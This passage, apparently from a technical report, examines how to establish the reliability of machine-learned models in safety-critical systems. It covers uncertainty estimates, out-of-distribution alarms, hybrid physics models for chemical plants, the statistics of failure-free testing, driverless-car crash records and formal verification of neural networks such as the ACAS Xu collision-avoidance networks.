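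A Gaussian process is a statistical model that provides its own error estimate. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and measures similarity with a function k that fades with distance. Its variance (the square of its typical error) at a new input x is

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x,X) K⁻¹ k(X,x)

Here X stands for the training inputs and K for the similarities among them, plus an allowance for noise. Far from the data, k(x,X) approaches zero, so the formula subtracts almost nothing and the variance rises to its level before training. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) shows both the error and the estimated uncertainty growing beyond the training data. Adding Gaussian processes to the trees made their uncertainty grow there too and reduced their errors, though a plain sum of three inputs is an easy test.

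The formula does not include the training outputs, although engineers usually use them to choose k. The estimate therefore mostly measures distance from the data. It gives no special warning of an abrupt change, such as a reaction that runs away above a temperature the plant has never reached.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a separate alarm to any model. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance D, which allows for inputs that normally move together:

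D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

μ is the average training input, and Σ records how much the inputs vary and how strongly they are correlated. Suppose a vessel's temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If the temperature is two above and the pressure two below, D is about 8.9. A check on separate ranges would treat these two states alike.

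Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, used this distance when they predicted the fuel consumption of ships. It showed in advance that a ship's data for a single month lay outside the training data of some models, even though that training data covered whole years. But when they tested models on new ships and conditions, the distances had little relation to the errors of the tree-based models. They treat a large distance as a warning but don't take a small one as evidence that an input resembles the training data.

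Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. It exploits the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. But the networks share a design and a training set, so they may all make the same mistake.

Rocha and colleagues tested both methods on an artificial ripple pattern that continued far beyond the training data. For 56.3% of the distant questions, the training data and the correct rule together determined the answer. The ensemble was confidently wrong on these questions, while the distance measures ranked them as the most uncertain. Rocha and colleagues count both results as failures, because a model that had found the rule would have known the answers. But an engineer whose system runs on an ordinary network would find the distance measures useful, because they flagged questions that the network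 was getting wrong.

Conformal prediction gives an error range with a guaranteed limit on its failure rate, instead of a score. Suppose a virtual sensor estimates a concentration, and the plant has 99 laboratory samples not used in training. If the sensor's 95th smallest error on these samples is 1.2 percentage points, the team reports every new estimate as plus or minus 1.2 points. With n samples and a permitted failure rate α, the general rule is to round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number and use the error with that rank, counting from the smallest.

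If new cases come from the same source as the samples, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the guarantee holds only on average across cases and no longer holds when conditions change. In this simple version, the interval is no wider at a temperature the plant has never reached.

The National Academies committee wants teams to calibrate uncertainty estimates for the conditions after deployment. This is easiest when the actual outcome is known quickly. A car can check its forecast of a pedestrian's path within seconds, but a laboratory result from a reactor may take hours. The committee adds that there is no general method for calibrating uncertainty in complicated outputs such as the shape of a tumour.

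It calls for public data sets, including some for detecting novel inputs, which are hard to collect because nobody can anticipate every kind of novelty. The answers treated as correct may also be doubtful. *What do we need subject matter experts for with plots like these?* (Martinez, 2022), a presentation from the American laboratory Sandia, describes a network that outlines structures in CT scans. The network agreed with human labels on 66.8% to 98.4% of a scan, depending on the material. For one material with 69.9% agreement, Martinez thought the network's outlines looked better than the human ones.

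### Narrow and drifting plant data

Process plants produce huge amounts of data about very few situations. *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (Thebelt, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) explains that operators keep a plant near a few settings they know work, and that better control systems narrow the data further by correcting disturbances sooner. Safety limits also keep the plant out of the states that safety functions are meant to handle. A company may have ten years of readings from a pressure vessel but none from a vessel about to burst, so a model meant to recognise that state must extrapolate.

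Old data also stop matching the plant. Sensors age or become coated with deposits, and their readings drift. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) adds that equipment fouls and companies modify their plants. Collecting new data often means stopping production, and many processes respond slowly, so the experiments may take longer than a producer of bulk chemicals can allow.

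Alarms that monitor only a model's inputs cannot detect some of this drift. If a catalyst loses activity, less of the raw material reacts, but the temperatures, pressures and flows can all stay in their usual ranges. The virtual sensor will then keep reporting the old concentration. Engineers can detect the change only by comparing the sensor's output with laboratory samples or with a calculation that must hold for the plant.

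### Building in mass and energy balances

Chemical engineers already have such calculations. Material that enters a tank must leave it, react or accumulate, and energy obeys a similar balance. A hybrid model writes these laws as equations and learns only the part that nobody knows well. For a stirred tank of constant volume V, with feed rate F and concentration c, the balance is

V × dc/dt = F × (c_in − c) − V × r(c, T)

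The left side is the change in the amount of the substance in the tank. The first term on the right is inflow minus outflow, and r is the reaction rate, which a network could learn from measured concentrations and temperatures. If the plant doubles the feed rate, the model can still predict well as long as the concentration c and temperature T stay within the range of the training data, because the equation handles the feed rate exactly. If the temperature rises above that range, the network has to extrapolate r, and the hybrid model is then no safer than the network it contains.

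Rocha and colleagues state as a general rule that a prediction is subject to the limits of every fitted part used to calculate it. An engineer can apply this rule from a diagram of the model, before running any tests. Himmel and colleagues also report that hybrid models extrapolate better than purely learned ones, but warn that equations are only as good as their assumptions and that detailed models of a whole plant are often too expensive to build and maintain.

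The shipping study by Kasahara and colleagues measures what such knowledge adds. In the standard engineering formula, the power a ship's main engine needs rises with the cube of the ship's speed. A ship sailing 10% slower therefore needs 73% of the power (0.9³) but takes 11% longer to cover the same distance, so it uses about 19% less fuel.

Kasahara and colleagues matched tracking data for dry bulk and container ships with the fuel consumption reported under European rules. On held-out data from 2021, the engineering formula overestimated total fuel by 6.5% for bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships, while the learned models came within a few percent. But when the researchers changed the ships' speeds in the calculation, the purely learned models predicted almost no change in fuel. As a result, in an illustrative cost-benefit analysis for bulk carriers, slowing down was worthwhile under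 the models that followed the formula but a waste of money under the purely learned ones.

Their hybrids avoid this by having the learned part correct the overall level of fuel use without receiving the speed or anything calculated from it, so the formula alone determines how fuel use changes with speed.

The training data contained speeds throughout. Extrapolation explained only a modest part of the flat response in the tree-based models, and measurement error did not explain it either. A model can therefore predict totals very accurately, on inputs that no distance alarm would flag, and still be wrong about what happens when an operator changes a setting. Anyone who wants to use a learned model for control should directly test how it responds to such changes.

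### When the equation is wrong

Physical knowledge helps only where the equation holds. The shipping study did not slow any real ships down, so its benchmark is the engineering formula itself. It cites an earlier test on tankers, which found that the cube law held near the design speed but that speed mattered less at the speeds the ships usually sailed. The models tied most closely to the formula also shared part of its overestimate. When Kasahara and colleagues added a correction for waves, the fuel saving that one of their best models predicted from slowing down fell to about a third.

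An engineer therefore has more reason to trust a hybrid built on a conservation law than one built on an approximation such as the cube law. Even a conservation law can mislead if the equation leaves something out. If a tank has a leak that the mass balance omits, the network will learn to overestimate the reaction rate to account for the missing material. The model will fit the old data well, then mispredict once someone repairs the leak.

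How well an equation fits the data does not always show whether it is sound. One of the most reliable models in the shipping study assumed that engines are most efficient at the load they were designed for. A statistical test rejected this assumption, so a team that relied on that test alone would have discarded the model. Yet the assumption restored the expected response to speed and left the totals nearly unbiased.

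### A controller that engineers can read

Another remedy is to learn a formula short enough for an engineer to check. Hein and Labisch tried this in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021). Their standard test problem was a stirred tank that must stay at a set temperature while the reaction that makes the polymer gives off heat. Both work for Siemens and used the company's simulation of the reactor.

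They first trained a neural network to imitate the simulated reactor, using 100 recipes in which they changed the temperature setting once at a random moment. A search program then bred formulas over 100 generations of 500 candidates, scoring each on the imitation reactor. It returned the best formula at each level of complexity, and plant experts helped to choose this one:

T̂ = T₋₃₀ − 2T + 2S − 1

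S is the temperature the operator wants, T the current temperature, T₋₃₀ the temperature 30 seconds earlier, and T̂ the target passed to the reactor's ordinary controller, which stays in place. All four are on a scale where one unit is about 6.5 °C. A few extra lines of code keep T̂ within the permitted range.

At four target temperatures, the formula reduced the deviation by 0.3%, 33.5%, 37.7% and 30.1% compared with the ordinary controller alone. The smallest gain came at the lowest permitted setting, where the formula could not increase the cooling any further. The results come from a simulation, and Hein and Labisch note that a real plant would need additional safety logic.

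With the formula, an engineer can work out on paper what would happen in conditions nobody has simulated. If the reactor is holding steady at the desired temperature, so that T₋₃₀ = T = S, the formula sets T̂ to S − 1, which is about 6.5 °C too low. This offset presumably compensates for the heat of the reaction, which makes the ordinary controller overshoot. In a batch that gave off little heat, the ordinary controller would eventually reach its target, and the tank would settle at T = S − ½, about 3 °C too cold. A reviewer could spot this in a few minutes and ask whether such batches occur.

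For a neural network, explanation tools are a weaker substitute. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) finds that these tools struggle when inputs are strongly correlated and when the system changes over time, both of which are true of a chemical plant.

A readable formula can still be wrong outside its data. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025), formulas found by a similar search had larger errors in sparse regions far from the centre of the training data. The polynomial fitted to the hump is also readable, but it gives −26.7 at x = 1.1. Reading a formula helps when the reviewer knows the process well enough to recognise an implausible answer.

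### Whether broader training data remove the problem

More varied data help within the region they cover. When Rocha and colleagues fitted y = x² with a network of twelve units, increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error within the range of the data from 0.399 to 0.052. But the network still continued in a straight line beyond the outermost joint. They conclude that neither more data nor larger models will remove this limit unless the model contains the rule that produced the data. They base this on theory and on small networks fitted to simple curves, which is weak evidence about large models trained on very varied data.

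Most tasks have too many combinations of conditions to cover them all. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards certification*, a collaboration between Airbus and Spanish researchers, that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their model uses 26 inputs to predict how close parts of an aircraft's fuselage are to failing. Covering every combination of just two values per input would take 67 million examples, and ten values per input would take 10²⁶.

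But networks classify new photographs well even though almost none of these photographs lie inside the convex hull of the training images. The networks evidently do not need training examples of every combination, perhaps because, as Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest, the features that matter vary in far fewer ways than the pixels do. The exponential count is therefore too pessimistic for some tasks, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

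Training a camera-based model on more varied images mostly moves the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation outwards. Once the training data include elk at dusk, the model can interpolate in that case, but it may still have to extrapolate for elk at dusk in falling snow. The added data are an improvement if the remaining gaps rarely come up in use. They also make the boundary harder to find, because nobody can list everything missing from a collection of a billion images.

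In a reactor, the missing data are often from dangerous states, which no responsible company will create on purpose. Engineers can simulate these states, but the model then learns the simulator's equations, including any mistakes in them. Broader data would not necessarily have helped the shipping models, which were trained on a wide range of speeds and still failed to learn the effect of speed.

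### Experiments that would settle the question

To find out whether an extrapolation alarm works, a team would have to hold back whole conditions from training, rather than random cases. Kasahara and colleagues did this by leaving out the largest ships, the fastest ships or an entire type of ship, then testing the models on the ships they had left out. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a hidden verification set, which for a pedestrian detector could cover weather, cities and camera positions missing from the training data.

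The experiment should report the share of dangerous errors that the alarm catches and how often it sounds when the model is right. An alarm that catches 99% of unusual images may still miss most of the dangerous errors if these occur mainly on images that look ordinary. The system's response to an alarm also matters, because a car cannot stop on a motorway every few minutes.

Testing a model meant for control requires changing the real process. An operator could vary a reactor's feed rate within safe limits and compare the measured response with the predictions of a learned model, a plain engineering model and a hybrid of the two, all fitted to the same earlier data. If the hybrid predicted the response well only where its equations were known to hold, engineers would know how far to rely on it. The experiment would not reach dangerous conditions, so engineers would still have to rely on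 the physics to predict what happens there.

Settling the dispute about broader data would require training a series of models on increasingly varied data and testing them all on the same withheld conditions. If errors under those conditions fell steadily even though no training data came close to them, the models would be learning something from the variety that carries over to new conditions. If errors fell only once the training data reached the withheld conditions, the added variety would only be extending the range over which the models interpolate. Nobody could distinguish these outcomes without a sealed test set, because a large enough collection of training data may already contain the test conditions.

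## Whether testing can show that failures are rare enough

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, a team would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. With a single copy, that would take about 342,000 years. The same calculation applies to hand-written software and learned models.

### How long a failure-free test has to run

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). For a confidence level C, the test has to continue until a system with failure rate λ would have only a 1 − C chance of lasting that long:

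e^(−λT) = 1 − C

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in N hours on average takes about 3N hours of testing without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, that is 3 × 10⁹ hours. The 3 million failure-free hours that Braband and Schäbe require for "proven in use" at SIL 1 therefore support a claim of one failure in a million hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7N hours.

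The formula holds only if test conditions match those in use, somebody notices every failure, and nobody changes the software during the test.

For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as the shutdown valve on a pressure vessel, engineers count demands instead of hours. About 3,000 correct responses in a row support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. A team can run that many tests in a laboratory.

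### The target of one in a billion

Aviation authorities derived the 10⁻⁹ figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The authorities assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the rate of system-caused accidents equally among them, which gives each a rate of one per billion flight hours.

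Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the figure as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a service life of 30 years, it implies about a 10% chance that a given catastrophic failure ever happens, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically. But they also quote the requirement's exemption, "excluding software faults", and argue that engineers who quantify every other risk should not exempt software.

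The difficulty is showing that software meets such a number. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run perfectly for t₀ hours. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer can therefore give only even odds that the program will run without failure for the same length of time again. To give even odds on the next billion hours, the observer must already have watched it run that long without failing.

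In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

Testing would still take too long if testers fixed bugs as they found them. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six experimental programs, recorded as testers removed successive bugs, and extended the trend to the target failure rate. For one program, the testers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. Testing first finds the bugs that cause the most failures, so each further bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

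Running tests quickly helps when a system receives inputs rarely in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that handles a single input a day needs 1.3 years. Flight controllers and cameras that watch the road are like the first system.

### Why authorities accepted ordinary software anyway

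Aircraft use software despite this. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation standards set numerical failure targets for hardware but deliberately avoid them for software, relying on integrity levels instead.

Hardware wears out, but a short program can be entirely free of faults, and then its failure rate is zero and it doesn't need a billion-hour test. Simple designs, careful reviews and making only small changes to trusted products all raise the probability that no fault remains. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and argued that good practice is evidence that a program may be perfect, but does not directly support any particular failure rate above zero.

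They were still dissatisfied with how certifiers used the argument. Users of IEC 61508 had not agreed on what following its recommended practices allows anyone to claim about a finished system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while acknowledging that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. A developer's good record helps only a little. By the formula in the 1993 paper, if all ten systems produced by a method have succeeded, the next has a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, chance of success. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough are often wrong.

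The argument is much weaker for learned models, because a team usually knows that its model is imperfect. If a pedestrian detector missed ten of 10,000 people in a test, nobody can argue that its failure rate may be zero. The team has to show that the rate is below a particular number, so it faces the problem of testing again.

The other supports for the safety argument are weaker too. Reviewers have no complete specification to check a model against, and the National Academies committee finds that formal methods do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. The traditional argument may still work for a small decision tree or a formula short enough to read.

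### Why 97% and one in a billion are hard to compare

The National Academies committee compared an error rate of 10⁻⁹ with the 97.0% ImageNet accuracy reported in a 2019 paper by Tan and Le on a network called EfficientNet. That figure is almost certainly top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. With a single guess, the network's accuracy was 84.3%, close to the best score on the original test set in the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues.

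A braking system has to act on one answer, and when only one answer counts, the error rate is about 16% instead of 3%. But many mistakes among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog, would be harmless on a road, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often a network would miss a pedestrian.

The units matter more than the choice of score. An error rate per image becomes a failure rate per hour only when someone specifies how many wrong images in a row cause harm. Pai works through such a conversion for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses seven or more:

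P(failure) = Σ (12 choose m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m = 7 to 12

Here p is the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. With p = 0.1, the probability of failure is about 5 in 100,000, below the target of 20 in 100,000. A network that misses one image in ten therefore meets the target, and Pai calculates that about 26,000 independent test images would be enough to check it.

The result depends on errors in different images being independent. If fog or a dirty lens hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, the probability of failure is 0.1, which is 500 times the target. The target is lenient because the pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. The same network would be unacceptable if a missed sign led directly to a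 crash.

### How far a car has to drive

Cars have a less demanding baseline than airliners, and there are far more of them to collect evidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the test-time formula to driverless cars, with miles in place of hours. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance needed at 95% confidence was

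3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American fatal crash rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 214 to 272 million miles without a fatal crash.

A car only as safe as a human driver would be involved in three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have a 5% chance of passing the test. A car ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time.

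### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for. It lists 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

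Outsiders have checked smaller parts of the record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re.

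| Analysis | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Estimated human crash rates in the same areas | 82% fewer crashes with any injury; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same areas and years | 68% fewer crashes that a driver would normally report to police; 81% fewer with injuries |
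| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Insured drivers in general | 88% fewer claims for property damage; 92% fewer for injury |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% fewer claims for property damage; 90% fewer for injury |

Waymo's percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than expected, which implies about 185 crashes against an expected 1,026. If the human benchmark is exact, so that chance is the only source of error, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For serious injuries and deaths, the company's figures imply about three crashes against an expected 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%, so both reductions are large even at the low end.

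The benchmark is inexact, though, because people do not report every minor crash, while driverless-car companies must report incidents that a human driver might ignore. IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Allowing for chance in a sample of about 64 Waymo crashes, the reduction is between 60% and 76%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

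The evidence on injuries is strong, at least for Waymo in these cities, because three kinds of data support the same conclusion. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not have to disclose their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but compares only the types of crash, not how often they happen.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash. Even if it were the only fatal crash in 271 million miles, the 95% interval for the fatal crash rate would run from 0.01 to 2.1 per 100 million miles. That range includes the national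 rate for human drivers, which is a poor baseline because it covers rural roads and motorways.

The record also covers the whole vehicle, which combines the learned models with radar, laser scanners, detailed maps and conventional software. It is good evidence that engineers can build a safe car with learned components, but it does not show how rarely those components fail.

### Ways to shorten the test

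Simulation can supply the hours, since 10,000 computers each running 1,000 times faster than real time would get through three billion hours in under two weeks. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap computing had made far longer tests possible than in 1993, but warned that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the program that decides whether each answer was right. If dangerous situations that the simulator omits cause one failure in ten million hours, three billion simulated hours without a failure will overstate the system's safety a hundredfold. Testing a model that takes camera images as input requires realistic images as well as realistic events, and the National Academies committee lists the difference between simulated and real data as a cause of distribution shift.

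Choosing difficult scenarios saves even more, because most driving is uneventful. The overall failure rate is

λ = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

where fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per mile and pᵢ is the probability that the car fails in it. Suppose all fatal failures happen when a pedestrian steps out at dusk, and this happens once in 10,000 miles. To show a rate below one in 100 million miles, the car must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 such encounters. About 30,000 successful tests would show this, instead of 300 million miles of ordinary driving.

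The reduction in testing depends on knowing how often each scenario occurs and on having a complete list of scenarios. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the team assumed, the real failure rate could be ten times the claimed limit. If the list leaves out a person pushing a bicycle across a motorway, the calculation treats that risk as zero.

An assessor can also count evidence from before the test. Bayesian methods combine prior confidence with test results, and conservative versions assume the worst about everything the prior evidence leaves open. For example, suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. She would need about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that high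 prior confidence could make road testing feasible.

With the same prior confidence, an assessor would still need more than 800 million hours of testing to show that a system meets the aviation target. She also has to justify being 90% sure before testing. If her confidence came from simulation, she needs a reason to think the simulator is accurate, and if it came from an earlier model, she needs a reason to think the new one is similar.

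### Why an update weakens the record

Waymo's 271 million miles were not all driven by the same version of its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain in their 1993 paper that even a repair may introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much harm the fault could do. Only long use without a failure can rule this out. Retraining a network increases this concern.

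Waymo has reported driving over four million miles a week. If it replaced its software every eight weeks, each version would cover about 32 million miles. Human drivers would have about 120 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo, at its recent rate, would have about 22. Waymo would probably notice if a new version doubled that rate. But human drivers would have only about 0.4 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a version that had none could still have a fatal crash rate several times higher than theirs.

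The old record still has some value, because successive versions share most of their design, hardware and test procedures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite methods for applying evidence from one version to the next. One assumes that the new version is an improvement, and an assessor who accepts this assumption needs separate evidence that the update did not make anything worse.

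### Experiments that would settle the question

An operating record cannot justify the first miles, because no record exists yet. Salako and Muhammad describe a partial answer, in which a company starts with limited use and expands as evidence accumulates, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low. Someone still has to decide, from tests and analysis, that the first stage is acceptable.

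After that, a company could test whether its record carries over from one version to the next. Before each update or new city, it would publish the injury rate it expected from simulation and earlier driving, then compare that prediction with the actual rate over the next ten million miles. If the predictions were repeatedly too optimistic, regulators would know not to rely on the old record. Twenty accurate predictions in a row would be encouraging, but the chance of error on the next one could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

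The logs would have to be detailed enough to support such checks. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides when a car should intervene. If its log records four failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Successful interventions are also hard to score, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

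Whether deaths fall in proportion to injuries is still an open question. They might not if a driverless car avoids most ordinary collisions but occasionally fails to brake at all. A fleet with three fatal crashes would need to drive about 620 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was below 1.25 per 100 million miles. Waymo could reach that distance in less than two years at its current pace, but the result would be an average over several versions of its software.

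Collecting such a record for an airliner function would take too long to be useful. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day with the same software, would need about 900 years to complete three billion hours.

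## Whether mathematical proof can do what testing cannot

A mathematical proof about a network takes no operating hours, because it covers every input in a region at once. Computer scientists call this formal verification. An engineer states a region X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ X

where f is the network. If the requirement is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside S. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to obtain, because X usually contains far too many inputs to try.

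### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input and two units of the kind that replace negative sums with zero:

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 when x is between 0 and 1. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5, and so does the second's. Adding the two maximums gives y ≤ 1, which is true but too loose to prove the requirement. The bound is loose because the units reach 0.5 at different inputs, the first at x = 1 and the second at x = 0.

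Splitting the region in half solves the problem. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 1, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. The two halves cover every x, which completes the proof.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the first unit's output never rises above the line 0.5x, and the second's never rises above 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding the lines gives y ≤ 0.5, because the x terms cancel. The best current verifiers also bound units with straight lines on large networks, and split the problem only where the lines are too loose.

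### Why larger networks are harder

Each unit whose sum is positive in some parts of the region and negative in others can double the number of cases. Twenty such units can create about a million cases, and 300 can create more than any computer could check one by one.

No shortcut is likely to work for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, by translating a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one unit is enough to evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

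1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. Adding the results for all the clauses shows whether they are all true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can do that.

This concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. When Katz and colleagues ran their verifier, they often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds settled the rest.

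### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

They tested the verifier, also called Reluplex, on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. The 45 networks together need less than three megabytes. Each has 300 units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Each network scores five possible instructions ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

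Engineers had checked the earlier system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still make an error in a situation that fell between any two of them. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten requirements as inequalities. Two of these required that the network never issue "clear of conflict" in situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both requirements for all 42 networks the researchers tried, taking 7.8 hours of computing for one and 3.5 hours for the other.

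Other requirements took longer to check. One about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program timed out on four more. It also timed out on a requirement that one network never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically. On another requirement, it found a counterexample after 11 hours, in which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. The researchers expected retraining to fix this.

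Of the 36 networks on which Reluplex finished checking one requirement, 35 failed it. The requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that the failures were later judged acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous instruction. The requirement had been wrong, and even with five well-understood inputs, engineers needed the counterexamples to work out what the networks should do. When a team drops a requirement that its model has just failed, an assessor should ask why.

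### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 report lists 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each query consists of a network, an input region, a requirement and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won the main part of the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of 3,373 queries. A simple entry that its author wrote as a baseline settled 1,551, so many of the queries were easy.

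The table shows the best result on six sets of queries. Where the organisers gave only a total time for a set, the limit is an average.

| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 5 | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | About 1.5 minutes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
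| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | About 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Recognising indoor objects when the camera moves slightly | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | About 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognising photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | About 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

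Progress on ACAS Xu has been substantial. Three tools settled all 186 queries, many within seconds, though on faster computers than those available in 2017.

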